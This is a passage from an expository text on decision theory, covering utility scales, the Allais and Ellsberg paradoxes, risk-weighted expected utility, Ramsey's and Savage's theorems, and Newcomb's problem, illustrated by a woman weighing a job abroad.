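The friend set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 for convenience. Suppose *v* is any other utility function whose expectation represents her preferences. She is indifferent between an outcome *x* and its standard gamble, which gives the best outcome with probability u(*x*), so *v* must assign them the same value:

*v*(*x*) = u(*x*) × *v*(best) + (1 − u(*x*)) × *v*(worst)

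Rearranging gives *v*(*x*) = *a* *u*(*x*) + *b*, where *a* = *v*(best) − *v*(worst) and *b* = *v*(worst). She prefers the best outcome to the worst, so *a* is positive. Any two utility functions that represent her preferences are therefore related by *u*′ = *au* + *b* with *a* > 0, so her utilities form an interval scale.

Multiplying the utilities by 100 and adding 20, for example, turns the 0.65 for going into 85 and the 0.6 for staying into 80, so she still goes. But taking the square roots of the utilities would misrepresent her preferences. The moderate job would have a utility of about 0.71 and its standard gamble an expected utility of 0.5, although she is indifferent between them.

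Lotteries can also extend the scale past its original ends, as with the utility of 1.2 for working from home after a year. She would assign it 1.2 if she were indifferent between the successful job and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of working from home and a 1/6 chance of the lonely return, since 5/6 × 1.2 = 1.

### What the numbers leave open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation it is legitimate to calculate. Her utilities reflect her feelings only insofar as those feelings affect her preferences among lotteries. The moderate job is halfway between the lonely return and the successful job on her scale because she would as soon have it as an even chance of the other two. She might still get far more pleasure from going from the lonely return to the moderate job than from going from the moderate job to the successful one.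 Like any interval scale, hers also can't be compared with her brother's.

Utility is also hard to separate from attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. The first cannot tolerate more than one cup. The second would enjoy two cups twice as much as one, but she wants a guaranteed minimum and would risk it only for a very valuable prize. If both maximize expected utility, each drinker's u(one cup) must be more than the average of u(none) and u(two), so the second cup must add less utility than the first. This seems right for the first drinker, but it contradicts what the second would report about how much she values coffee.

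In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that explaining caution over small bets by the declining utility of money implies implausible caution over large ones. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. If she maximizes expected utility and is averse to risk, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Her refusal of the small bet implies that each time her wealth rises by $210, the utility of a further dollar falls to at most ten elevenths of what it was. At that rate, the utility of even an unlimited gain stays below a fixed ceiling, which is too low to outweigh the loss of $1,000. Few people who refuse the small bet would also refuse the large one if the prize were a billion dollars, so their reluctance over small bets probably has some source other than the declining utility of money.

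### Whether utilities measure wellbeing

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi thought that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities could justify utilitarianism, which ranks situations by their total wellbeing. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, observes that earlier utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham had given almost no reason for adding up people's wellbeing instead of combining it in some other way.

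Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem uses one ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall, and one for each person by how good they are for that person. It assumes that all these rankings obey the four axioms. It also assumes that if a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that one can choose a utility function for each person so that the sum of their expected utilities represents the overall ranking. Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem derives a similar sum from the preferences of someone who has an equal chance of being each member of society.

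Amartya Sen and later John Weymark objected that a sum of such utilities may not be a sum of wellbeing. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. One policy gives two people a wellbeing of 4 each, and another gives 9 to one of them and 0 to the other. The unequal policy has more total wellbeing (9 against 8), but the equal policy has the larger sum of utilities (4 against 3). Choosing by the sum of utilities would then favour the worse off, as prioritarians do, which a utilitarian rejects. The axioms don't exclude this, because each person's outcomes would still have the same order by utility as by wellbeing.

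Harsanyi saw no difficulty, replying that Sen would have people choose policies by adding up utilities, as good utilitarians do, and merely forbid them to call those utilities welfare. Sen imagined a conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could stand for if they are not von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the other answers that they reflect his introspection. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a quantity meaningless without a procedure for measuring it, while Sen thought that we can grasp directly how much better one life is than another. She rejects both positions and argues that the word "wellbeing" did not refer to any single quantity before decision theory existed. Several quantities rank a person's outcomes in the same order but space them differently, and people's use of the word did not pick out one of them. If she is right, Harsanyi was free to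 use the word for the quantity that lotteries reveal, and his critics' objection concerns only the meaning of a word.

Greaves presents her conclusion about the word's meaning as tentative. Even if she is right, the choice between quantities matters in practice, because it determines which policy is better in the square-root example. The example of the second coffee drinker gives some reason to measure benefit differently, since it is natural to think that each cup does her equal good. Greaves also accepts the separate objection that the theorem supports only a weighted sum of wellbeing. Even if each person's utility matches their wellbeing apart from the choice of zero and unit, the theorem doesn't make those units equal across people.

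Other theorists have tried to close the gap between utility and wellbeing. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that a proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it made the normative case. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) consider how to extend a ranking of riskless options to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. If a utilitarian ranks riskless options by total wellbeing, and the extended ranking adds up utilities, then both sums must rank riskless options the same way. When each person's wellbeing can vary smoothly and independently of everyone else's, this happens only if each person's utility is a positive multiple of their wellbeing plus a constant. This reasoning helps only those who are already utilitarians about riskless options, because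 it assumes that view without arguing for it.

The woman's utilities are a poor guide to her wellbeing. She ranks the successful job highest partly because the salary would pay for her parents' care. To measure her wellbeing, the friend would have to ask which lotteries are better for her rather than which she prefers, and her answers might be different.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the best-known test of independence in 1953. It consists of two choices, one between lotteries A and B and one between lotteries C and D. One can picture each lottery as drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

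| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Lottery A gives 100 million for certain. Lottery B gives a 0.1 chance of 500 million and a 0.89 chance of 100 million, but also a 0.01 chance of nothing. Many people choose A over B. Neither lottery C nor lottery D guarantees a prize. D's prize is five times as large as C's, and the chance of winning it is only slightly lower (0.10 instead of 0.11). Many of the people who choose A over B also choose D over C.

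No utilities can represent this pair of preferences. If someone prefers A to B, then u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0)

If she also prefers D to C, then 0.1u(500) + 0.9u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100)

which is the opposite. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much she likes money. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in A as in B, and the same prize in C as in D. By independence she can ignore them, and then the two choices are identical.

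*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalyses 81 experiments from 29 studies to measure how often people choose this way. The table gives results for six of these experiments, by John Conlisk, by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, and by Baillon and colleagues. The letters stand for the corresponding options in each experiment.

| Experiment | Largest prize | People | Consistent with expected utility | A and D | B and C |
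|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, basic version | $5 million, hypothetical | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, options described in three steps | $5 million, hypothetical | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | millions, hypothetical | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | about $28, real | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, students | about $28, real | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
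| Baillon and colleagues, one of four versions | about $23, real | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

In most of these experiments, only a minority of people chose both A and D, although textbooks often report that most people do. Blavatskyy and colleagues call the paradox fragile. People choose A and D more often when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the highest, and when the experimenter lists each prize's probability instead of describing the options in stages. Their choices also depend on how B divides the probability it takes from the middle prize. Allais moved 0.11 of probability away from the middle prize, nearly all of it to the highest prize. When experimenters split the probability about evenly between the highest prize and nothing, as Baillon and colleagues did, more people choose B and C than A and D.

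These findings weaken the claim that people reliably choose A and D, but they give less support to expected utility theory. Choosing B and C also violates independence, and more than half of the people in the last row did so. The theory fits best with small real prizes, where the choices of more than nine in ten of Huck and Müller's students were consistent with it. A decision about moving abroad is more like the choices with large hypothetical prizes.

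Some of the violations may be due to random error, which could affect one choice more than the other. Researchers still disagree about whether random error explains a related pattern, also due to Allais, called the common ratio effect. For example, someone prefers 3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of 4,000, but prefers a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 0.25 chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing, so these preferences violate independence. McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues thought that comparing people's choices is unreliable when choice is partly random. They compared people's valuations of the lotteries instead and found no systematic sign of the effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that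 valuation tests are themselves biased. They use a stricter test of paired choices, which they prove is unbiased under common models of random choice, and find that the effect is highly prevalent in existing data.

### Mistake or regret

Savage had the common preferences when he first saw the problem. He then set out the prizes by ticket, as in the first table above, noticed that tickets 12 to 100 made no difference to either choice, and changed one of his choices. He concluded that he had corrected an error. Conlisk's results give this view some support. When he described the same prizes and probabilities in three steps, the share of consistent people rose from about half to nearly three quarters. But the violations do not always disappear on reflection. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against independence in 1974, many still violated it.

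Even someone who accepts that she has made a mistake must still work out which preference to change. Buchak adapts an example from Savage about a buyer who would add $200 to the price of a car for a radio, but would not pay $200 to have one installed in the same car. He can become consistent by refusing the radio or by paying for the installation. The axioms allow both, so to choose between them he needs to know how much he really wants a radio. Likewise, a person with the Allais preferences can switch from A to B or from D to C.

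Another reply keeps the preferences but describes the outcomes differently. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows that she turned down a certain 100 million. If she chose D and got nothing, she would not have this regret, because C offered no certain prize. The contradiction disappears if "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome. Suppose 500 million has a utility of 1, 100 million 0.9, nothing 0, and nothing with regret −0.2. Then A has an expected utility of 0.9 and B has 0.1 + 0.801 − 0.002 = 0.899, while C has 0.099 and D has 0.1, so she maximizes expected utility by preferring A to B and D to C.

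This reply is plausible for a person who would feel the regret, but it needs limits on redescribing outcomes, which Broome and others have looked for. It also faces the difficulty Wedgwood raised, because "nothing, with regret at turning down a certain 100 million" cannot be a prize in every lottery. Bradley and Stefánsson developed a version based on Jeffrey's theory, in which the agent can have preferences about what would have happened if she had chosen differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes the Allais preferences rational without appealing to a feeling of regret.

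### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak rejects independence and holds that people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities. In her theory an agent has a utility function, a probability function and also a risk function *r*. To evaluate an option, one arranges its outcomes from worst to best, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and calculates

REU = u(*x*₁) + Σ *r*(probability of getting *x*ᵢ or better) × (u(*x*ᵢ) − u(*x*ᵢ₋₁))

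where the sum runs from *i* = 2 to *n*. The calculation starts with the utility that the agent is sure to get. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r* of the chance of getting at least that much. The function *r* never decreases, and it runs from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of only one quarter, so the agent is cautious.

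If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the four Allais options have the following values.

| Option | Calculation | REU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.1² × 0.5 | 0.495 |
| C | 0.11² × 0.5 | 0.006 |
| D | 0.1² × 1 | 0.010 |

She prefers A to B and D to C. The theory also distinguishes the two coffee drinkers. The second can value each cup equally and still prefer one cup to the coin toss, because with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, one cup is worth 0.5 to her and the toss is worth 0.5² = 0.25. Buchak's representation theorem, which replaces independence with weaker axioms, shows that a rich enough set of preferences determines the risk function and the probabilities exactly, and the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

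A risk function would change the utilities implied by the woman's answers about the bag of balls. Suppose she gives the same answers, 60 for life at home and 50 for the moderate job, but *r*(*p*) = *p*². A standard gamble with a chance *p* of success is then worth *p*², so life at home has a utility of 0.36 and the moderate job 0.25. If she goes, she has a 0.8 chance of at least the moderate job and a 0.5 chance of the successful one. Going is worth 0.8² × 0.25 + 0.5² × 0.75 = 0.3475, slightly less than staying. The friend therefore cannot tell from the standard gambles alone whether to advise her to go. The friend would also need to find out whether she obeys independence, for instance by asking her about lotteries with three prizes.

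Opponents of Buchak's theory object that people who follow it are inconsistent over time. Suppose the person with the values in the table must choose between A and B, and someone offers to tell her beforehand, for free, whether her ticket is among numbers 12 to 100. If it is, A and B both give her 100 million. If it is not, she will be choosing between a certain 100 million, worth 0.5, and a 10/11 chance of 500 million, worth about 0.83. She can foresee that she would take the gamble. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing B, which she now ranks below A, so she should refuse free information that bears on her choice. Someone who maximizes expected utility never has to refuse free information of this kind. Defenders of such theories reply either that the agent can avoid the inconsistency or that it isn't irrational.

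## Where the probabilities come from

Every lottery used to measure utility came with stated probabilities. When the friend asked the woman about a bag with 60 winning balls, both could find the chance of winning by counting. Her calculation about the job used probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three ways it might turn out, but she had nothing to count that would show how likely a particular job and city were to suit her.

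### Chances, evidence and credences

People use the word "probability" for several different things. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of trick coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A man picks up a coin and cannot tell which kind it is. The chance of heads, which is a physical feature of the coin and the way he tosses it, is either 0.8 or 0.2. His evidence favours neither kind, so it supports heads to degree 0.5. But he has a hunch that the coin is lucky, so his credence in heads, which is how confident he is of it, is 0.7.

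If the man knew the chance, he should adopt it as his credence. He doesn't, so his credence should follow his evidence. The woman would find it hard to do either exactly. Records of how often people settle happily abroad would help her, but the proportion will depend on whether she looks at everyone who has moved, everyone this employer has hired, or only people of her age and temperament.

The economist John Maynard Keynes held that a body of evidence stands in a definite probability relation to each conclusion, so two people with the same evidence should believe the conclusion to the same degree. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey answered that he could not perceive these relations and suspected that nobody else could either, because people agree so little about them. He argued that nobody claims to know how probable "this is red" makes "that is blue", although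 the relation between such simple propositions should be the easiest to see.

Even if Keynes was right, the woman has to act on her own estimate of what the evidence supports. So in most choices, the probabilities in the formula are credences. If they are unreasonable, the calculation may lead her to choose badly, so she has good reason to check them against records and evidence where she can.

Credences are no easier to introspect than utilities. Ramsey thought that the strength of a belief consists in how far we would act on it, not in how strongly we feel it, since people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He looked for a way to measure this strength from preferences.

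### Ramsey's method

The obvious way to measure the woman's credence is to offer her a bet. If she would pay at most €80 for a ticket that pays €100 if the post suits her, her credence that it will suit her seems to be 0.8. Ramsey thought this method sound but inexact, because an extra euro may be worth less to her the more she has, she may enjoy or dislike betting, and the offer of a bet may itself change her opinion.

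Using utilities in place of money would remove the first problem, but measuring utilities with lotteries requires probabilities, which are what we are trying to measure. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) reconstructs Ramsey's solution to this circularity in four steps.

**Finding an even chance.** Ramsey looks for a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, which he calls ethically neutral. For the woman this might be E, "the serial number on the banknote in my purse is even". Adding E or its negation to any outcome makes that outcome no better or worse for her. The friend then asks her to compare two prospects:

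- the successful job if E is true, and the lonely return if it is false
- the lonely return if E is true, and the successful job if it is false

Suppose she is indifferent between them. If *b* is her credence in E, and *s* and *l* are the utilities of success and the lonely return, then

*bs* + (1 − *b*)*l* = *bl* + (1 − *b*)*s*, which simplifies to (2*b* − 1)(*s* − *l*) = 0

She prefers success to the lonely return, so *s* − *l* is not 0 and *b* must be 0.5. The friend has found one of her credences without knowing any of her utilities. The derivation assumes that she maximizes expected utility. It also assumes that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out.

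**Comparing differences in utility.** E now works like a fair coin, so each outcome has a weight of one half. To find out whether the step from life at home up to success is larger than the step from the lonely return up to the moderate job, the friend offers her a choice between "success if E, the lonely return if not" and "life at home if E, the moderate job if not". She prefers the first prospect exactly when *s* + *l* is greater than *h* + *m*, or equivalently when *s* − *h* is greater than *m* − *l*. With her earlier utilities, *s* + *l* is 1 and *h* + *m* is 1.1, so she prefers the second prospect, and the step from the lonely return up to the moderate job is larger.

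The scale again runs from 0 for the lonely return to 1 for success. Any outcome that she ranks equal to "success if E, the lonely return if not" is halfway between the two and gets 0.5. The moderate job is one such outcome. An outcome halfway between the moderate job and success gets 0.75, and an outcome halfway between the moderate job and that one gets 0.625. She ranks life at home slightly below this last outcome, and further halving would narrow the range for its utility towards 0.6.

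**Reading off other credences.** Let Z be an outcome that she ranks level with the prospect "X if P, Y if not". Then

credence in P = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y))

Here P can be something she cares about, provided that X and Y already include whether P is true. If P is "the post suits me", X is the successful job, with a utility of 1, and Y is giving up an unsuitable post within weeks and getting her old job back, with a utility of 0.3. If she would be indifferent between a promotion at home with a utility of 0.86 and getting X if P is true and Y if it is false, her credence that the post will suit her is (0.86 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8. This agrees with her original table, where the two columns in which the post suits her add up to 0.8. If she does the same for "the post and the city both suit me" and gets 0.5, the remaining 0.3 is the probability of the middle column.

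Ramsey had to assume that a person's credence comes out the same whichever prizes are used to measure it. If the friend used the lonely return as the worse prize, she should rank the new prospect level with an outcome of utility 0.8. If she ranked it level with an outcome of utility 0.7, her credence would come out as 0.7, and no single credence would fit her rankings with both sets of prizes.

The method also assumes that she maximizes expected utility, which Ramsey regarded as only a useful approximation to how people act. Bradley therefore reads Ramsey's axioms as conditions under which belief can be measured, and thinks they do little to show that a rational person must maximize expected utility. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of these probabilities and treated them as a condition of consistency on the theory that we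 maximize expected utility.

Some philosophers doubt that any proposition is ethically neutral. Even the banknote's serial number matters to someone who will get a free holiday if the number is even. Bradley replies that the method only requires E to make no difference to the agent's attitude to other propositions, and that some propositions come close enough to meeting this requirement. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new representation theorem that doesn't use ethical neutrality. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility.

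Jeffrey also objected that the woman must treat it as a real possibility that a banknote could settle whether she succeeds abroad, and anyone who persuaded her of this would have changed the beliefs the friend is trying to measure. Bradley suggests asking her which prospect she would prefer if both were reliable, without trying to convince her that they are. She then has to judge by introspection which of the two she prefers, which is easier than judging that her credence is 0.8. But the friend is then no longer working only from her observed choices.

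### Savage's theorem

Savage also started from preferences, but he obtained probabilities before utilities and used no ethically neutral propositions. If someone prefers a bet that pays €100 if the post suits her to one that pays €100 if the city does, Savage concludes that she thinks the post is more likely to suit her than the city is. He stated seven postulates under which such comparisons lead to numerical probabilities.

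| Postulate | What it requires of her preferences |
|---|---|
| P1 | She can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive |
| P2 | If two acts have the same outcome in certain states, it makes no difference to her choice between them what that outcome is |
| P3 | She ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state they occur in, leaving aside states she treats as impossible |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize |
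| P5 | She is not indifferent between all acts |
| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not reverse her preference |
| P7 | If she likes an act at least as much as every outcome another act could have, she likes it at least as much as that act |

P7 is needed only when there are infinitely many outcomes. Most authors call P2 the sure-thing principle, but Savage introduced that principle as an informal idea that motivates both P2 and P3 (Baccelli and Hartmann 2023, *The Sure-Thing Principle*).

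Suppose the employer offers the woman two contracts that differ in salary and holidays but have the same terms for resigning. If the post does not suit her, she will resign, and the outcome will be the same under either contract. P2 therefore says she should choose between them by considering only what happens if the post suits her. If the employer adds the same severance payment to both contracts, her choice should stay the same. The independence axiom requires something similar for lotteries with known probabilities, and the usual Allais choices violate both this axiom and P2.

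P2 also makes comparisons between bets behave like comparisons of probability. If A is more probable than B, and C cannot happen together with either, then "A or C" must be more probable than "B or C". Suppose she would rather bet on A than on B. Adding C to both bets changes only what they pay if C happens, and both then pay the prize. By P2 this shared change cannot affect her preference, so she would rather bet on "A or C" than on "B or C".

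These comparisons only put events in order. We can get numbers by comparing bets on an event with bets on a hundred numbered tickets that she considers equally likely to be drawn. If she would rather bet on the post suiting her than on any 79 of the tickets, but would rather bet on 81 tickets than on the post, her credence is between 0.79 and 0.81. With more tickets, the friend can narrow the range as far as she likes, and P6 guarantees that there are enough unlikely events to do this.

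Once every event has a probability, each act is in effect a lottery, so Savage could derive utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had. His theorem shows that the agent's preferences are represented by one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. He offered the postulates as maxims and asked readers whether they try to follow them. Bradley thinks this gives Savage an advantage over Ramsey in justifying the theory, because someone can find the sure-thing principle attractive without already believing in expected utility.

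### Anscombe and Aumann's shortcut

Savage needed a rich supply of states and a long proof because he started without any known probabilities. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the problem by including a device with agreed chances, such as a roulette wheel. In their theory an act assigns a lottery to each state. They compared the uncertain state to the result of a horse race, so a bet might give its holder one roulette lottery if one horse wins and a different lottery if another does.

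Acts of this kind can be mixed in fixed proportions, like ordinary lotteries. The HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* sets out completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence axioms that closely follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The theory also requires the decision-maker to rank lotteries the same way in every state. It works even with only a few states, because the roulette wheel provides the fine gradations of probability that Savage had to get from the events themselves.

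Measuring a credence then takes one series of questions. The friend offers the woman a choice between €100 if the post suits her and €100 if she draws a winning ball from the bag, and changes the number of winning balls until she is indifferent. If that happens at 80 balls out of a hundred, her credence that the post will suit her is 0.8. This method is simple, but Anscombe and Aumann take some probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them all.

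### When a prize is worth more in some states

Both proofs assume that a prize is worth the same to the woman in whichever state she gets it. Bradley considers this very implausible, since hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot day. The assumption affects what we can conclude about her credences, because money may also matter more to her in some states than in others.

Suppose she is indifferent between winning €10,000 if the post suits her and winning €10,000 if it doesn't. The table gives two explanations, with a utility of 0 for winning nothing in either state.

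| | Post suits her | Post does not suit her |
|---|---|---|
| *Money is worth the same in both states* | | |
| Credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility of €10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Credence × utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Money is worth more if the post is bad* | | |
| Credence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of €10,000 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Credence × utility | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the second explanation she is fairly confident of getting the post, but €10,000 would matter four times as much to her if she were stuck in a bad job abroad. Her bets depend only on the products of probability and utility, which are the same on both explanations. If the utilities of all other sums differ between the states in the same ratio, her preferences between money bets on the post can't show which explanation is right. Anscombe and Aumann's bag doesn't help, because on either explanation she would be indifferent between a bet on the post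 and a bet on a bag with 50 winning balls.

Her preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, so his theorem assigns her a credence of 0.5. The theorem yields a single probability function only because it requires utilities that do not vary with the state. If money is worth more to her when the post is bad, the 0.5 is wrong, and the friend could give her bad advice by using it in other decisions. In her original table, the probability that the city suits her, given that the post does, is 5/8. If her credence that the post suits her were 0.5, taking the job would have an expected utility of 0.5 × (5/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 0.5), or about 0.41, and she should stay at home. With her actual credence of 0.8, the expected utility is 0.65, and she should take the job.

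If outcomes include the state, "€10,000 with a good post" and "€10,000 with a bad post" can have different utilities. But then Savage's constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, make no sense. Economists have proposed many ways to fix this within his framework, but Bradley finds that they all add complexity and further assumptions. He prefers Ramsey's method, in which outcomes can include their states from the start.

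In this case, the method would use the banknote to compare "€10,000 and a good post if E, no money and a bad post if not" with "no money and a good post if E, €10,000 and a bad post if not". Both prospects give her an even chance of a good post, so they differ only in what the money is worth to her. If she is indifferent, the money is worth the same to her whether the post is good or bad. If she prefers the second prospect, it is worth more when the post is bad. No real choice could offer her these prospects, because a banknote cannot make a post suit her, so the friend has to ask her to imagine them, as in Bradley's reply to Jeffrey.

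Even if an agent's utilities are constant, the probabilities derived from a theorem may not match her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions that an agent's preferences might satisfy Savage's axioms but have little connection with what she believes and desires.

### Ellsberg's urn

Some preferences have no suitable credence. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow Savage's postulates nor wish to. In the best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays as follows.

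| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people most often preferred "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If they maximize expected utility and prefer more money to less, the first preference implies that P(red) is greater than P(black). The second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) is greater than P(red). No credences satisfy both conditions, however much people value the $100. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

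These choices are attractive because the person making them knows her chances. "Red" has a one-third chance of winning and "black or yellow" has a two-thirds chance, while the other two bets depend on the unknown proportion. Ellsberg called a situation ambiguous when people have little confidence in their own probability estimates. He tried his examples on leading economists and statisticians, and some, including Savage himself, kept their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms.

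The statistician Howard Raiffa replied that these preferences are a mistake, which a fair coin can expose. Imagine one option that gives the "red" bet on heads and the "black or yellow" bet on tails, and another that gives "black" on heads and "red or yellow" on tails. Someone with the common preferences likes the first option's bet better whichever way the coin lands, so it seems that she should prefer the first option. But if the ball is red, the first option wins only on heads and the second only on tails. If it is black, the reverse is true, and if it is yellow, both win only on tails. Whatever the colour, each option has an even chance of paying $100, so she seems to have no reason to prefer either. Ellsberg answered that the coin either changes the original problem or leads to a preference that people may reasonably reject.

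His own proposal was to replace the single credence with a range. The agent calculates an act's expected utility with her best estimate of the probabilities, and again with the least favourable probabilities she considers reasonable. She then takes a weighted average of the two, with a weight ρ for her confidence in the best estimate. Suppose winning has a utility of 3, her best estimate is one third for each colour, and any proportion of black to yellow is possible. If ρ is one half, the bets have these values:

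| Bet | Best estimate | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Black or yellow | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This gives the common preferences, and so does any ρ below 1. When ρ is 1, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. A minority of people prefer the two bets with unknown chances, and Ellsberg considered them just as reasonable. He later added a weight for the best case to account for their preferences.

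The woman's evidence about the post is more like the black balls than the red. Perhaps 0.8 is only her best estimate of the probability that the post will suit her, and she considers anything from 0.7 to 0.9 reasonable. Taking the post then has an expected utility of 0.65 on her best estimate and about 0.57 in the worst case. If ρ is one half, the weighted average is about 0.61 and she should go. If ρ is one quarter, it is about 0.59 and she should stay. Her choice now depends on how much she trusts her estimate, and the standard formula does not account for that trust.

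Since the 1980s economists have developed many theories of this sort with full sets of axioms. In one, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the agent considers only the least favourable probabilities in her range. None has been as widely accepted as Savage's theory was. It is also uncertain how strongly people avoid ambiguity. Laboratory studies in the 1960s and 1970s found Ellsberg's pattern to be frequent and systematic. But in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point at which people become indifferent between Ellsberg's known and unknown bets, and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary phenomenon.

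### Evidence or effects

A person with precise credences still has to decide which of them to use. The formula weights each outcome by its probability "given" the act. Evidential decision theorists take this to be the credence she would have in the outcome if she learned that she performs the act. Causal decision theorists take it to be her credence that the act would bring the outcome about. These credences are equal in the woman's original problem, but they differ when an act is a sign of something it doesn't influence.

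The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a version set in a game show. A contestant faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She will receive the opaque box in any case and must decide whether to take the transparent one too. Yesterday an oracle predicted her choice. The organizers put the million in the opaque box if the oracle predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise they left it empty. She is 99% confident that the prediction is right, whichever choice she makes, and her choice can't affect what is already in the box.

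If utilities equal dollars, the evidential calculation is

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

so she should take one box. The predictor doesn't need to be nearly so good. With these prizes, one box has the higher evidential value whenever the prediction is more than 50.05% reliable.

For the causal calculation, let *q* be her credence that the million is in the opaque box. Her choice makes no difference to the contents, so *q* is the same for both acts:

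- one box: *q* × 1,000,000
- both boxes: *q* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000 = *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever *q* is. Causal theorists support this answer with a dominance argument. Whether or not the million is there, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. She would take both if she could see inside the opaque box, and it seems odd to choose differently just because she can't.

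In more realistic choices too, an act can be evidence for something it does not influence. Suppose the woman believes that restless people are more likely to accept jobs abroad and less likely to be happy in any city. Before deciding, her credences in the three columns are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If she learned that she was going to accept, she would think herself more likely to be restless, and her credences would become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Taking the job then has an evidential expected utility of 0.55, below the 0.6 for staying. But accepting would not make her restless, so its causal expected utility remains 0.65. The causal answer seems better in this case, because it would be strange for her to turn down a job that she expects to be good for her only to avoid a bad sign about her character.

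The philosopher Arif Ahmed describes cases in which the causal answer looks wrong. Suppose someone is certain that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything people do. Let D be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws make it inevitable that she keeps her arm down. She can bet on D either by raising her arm or by keeping it down.

| | D is true | D is false |
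|---|---|---|
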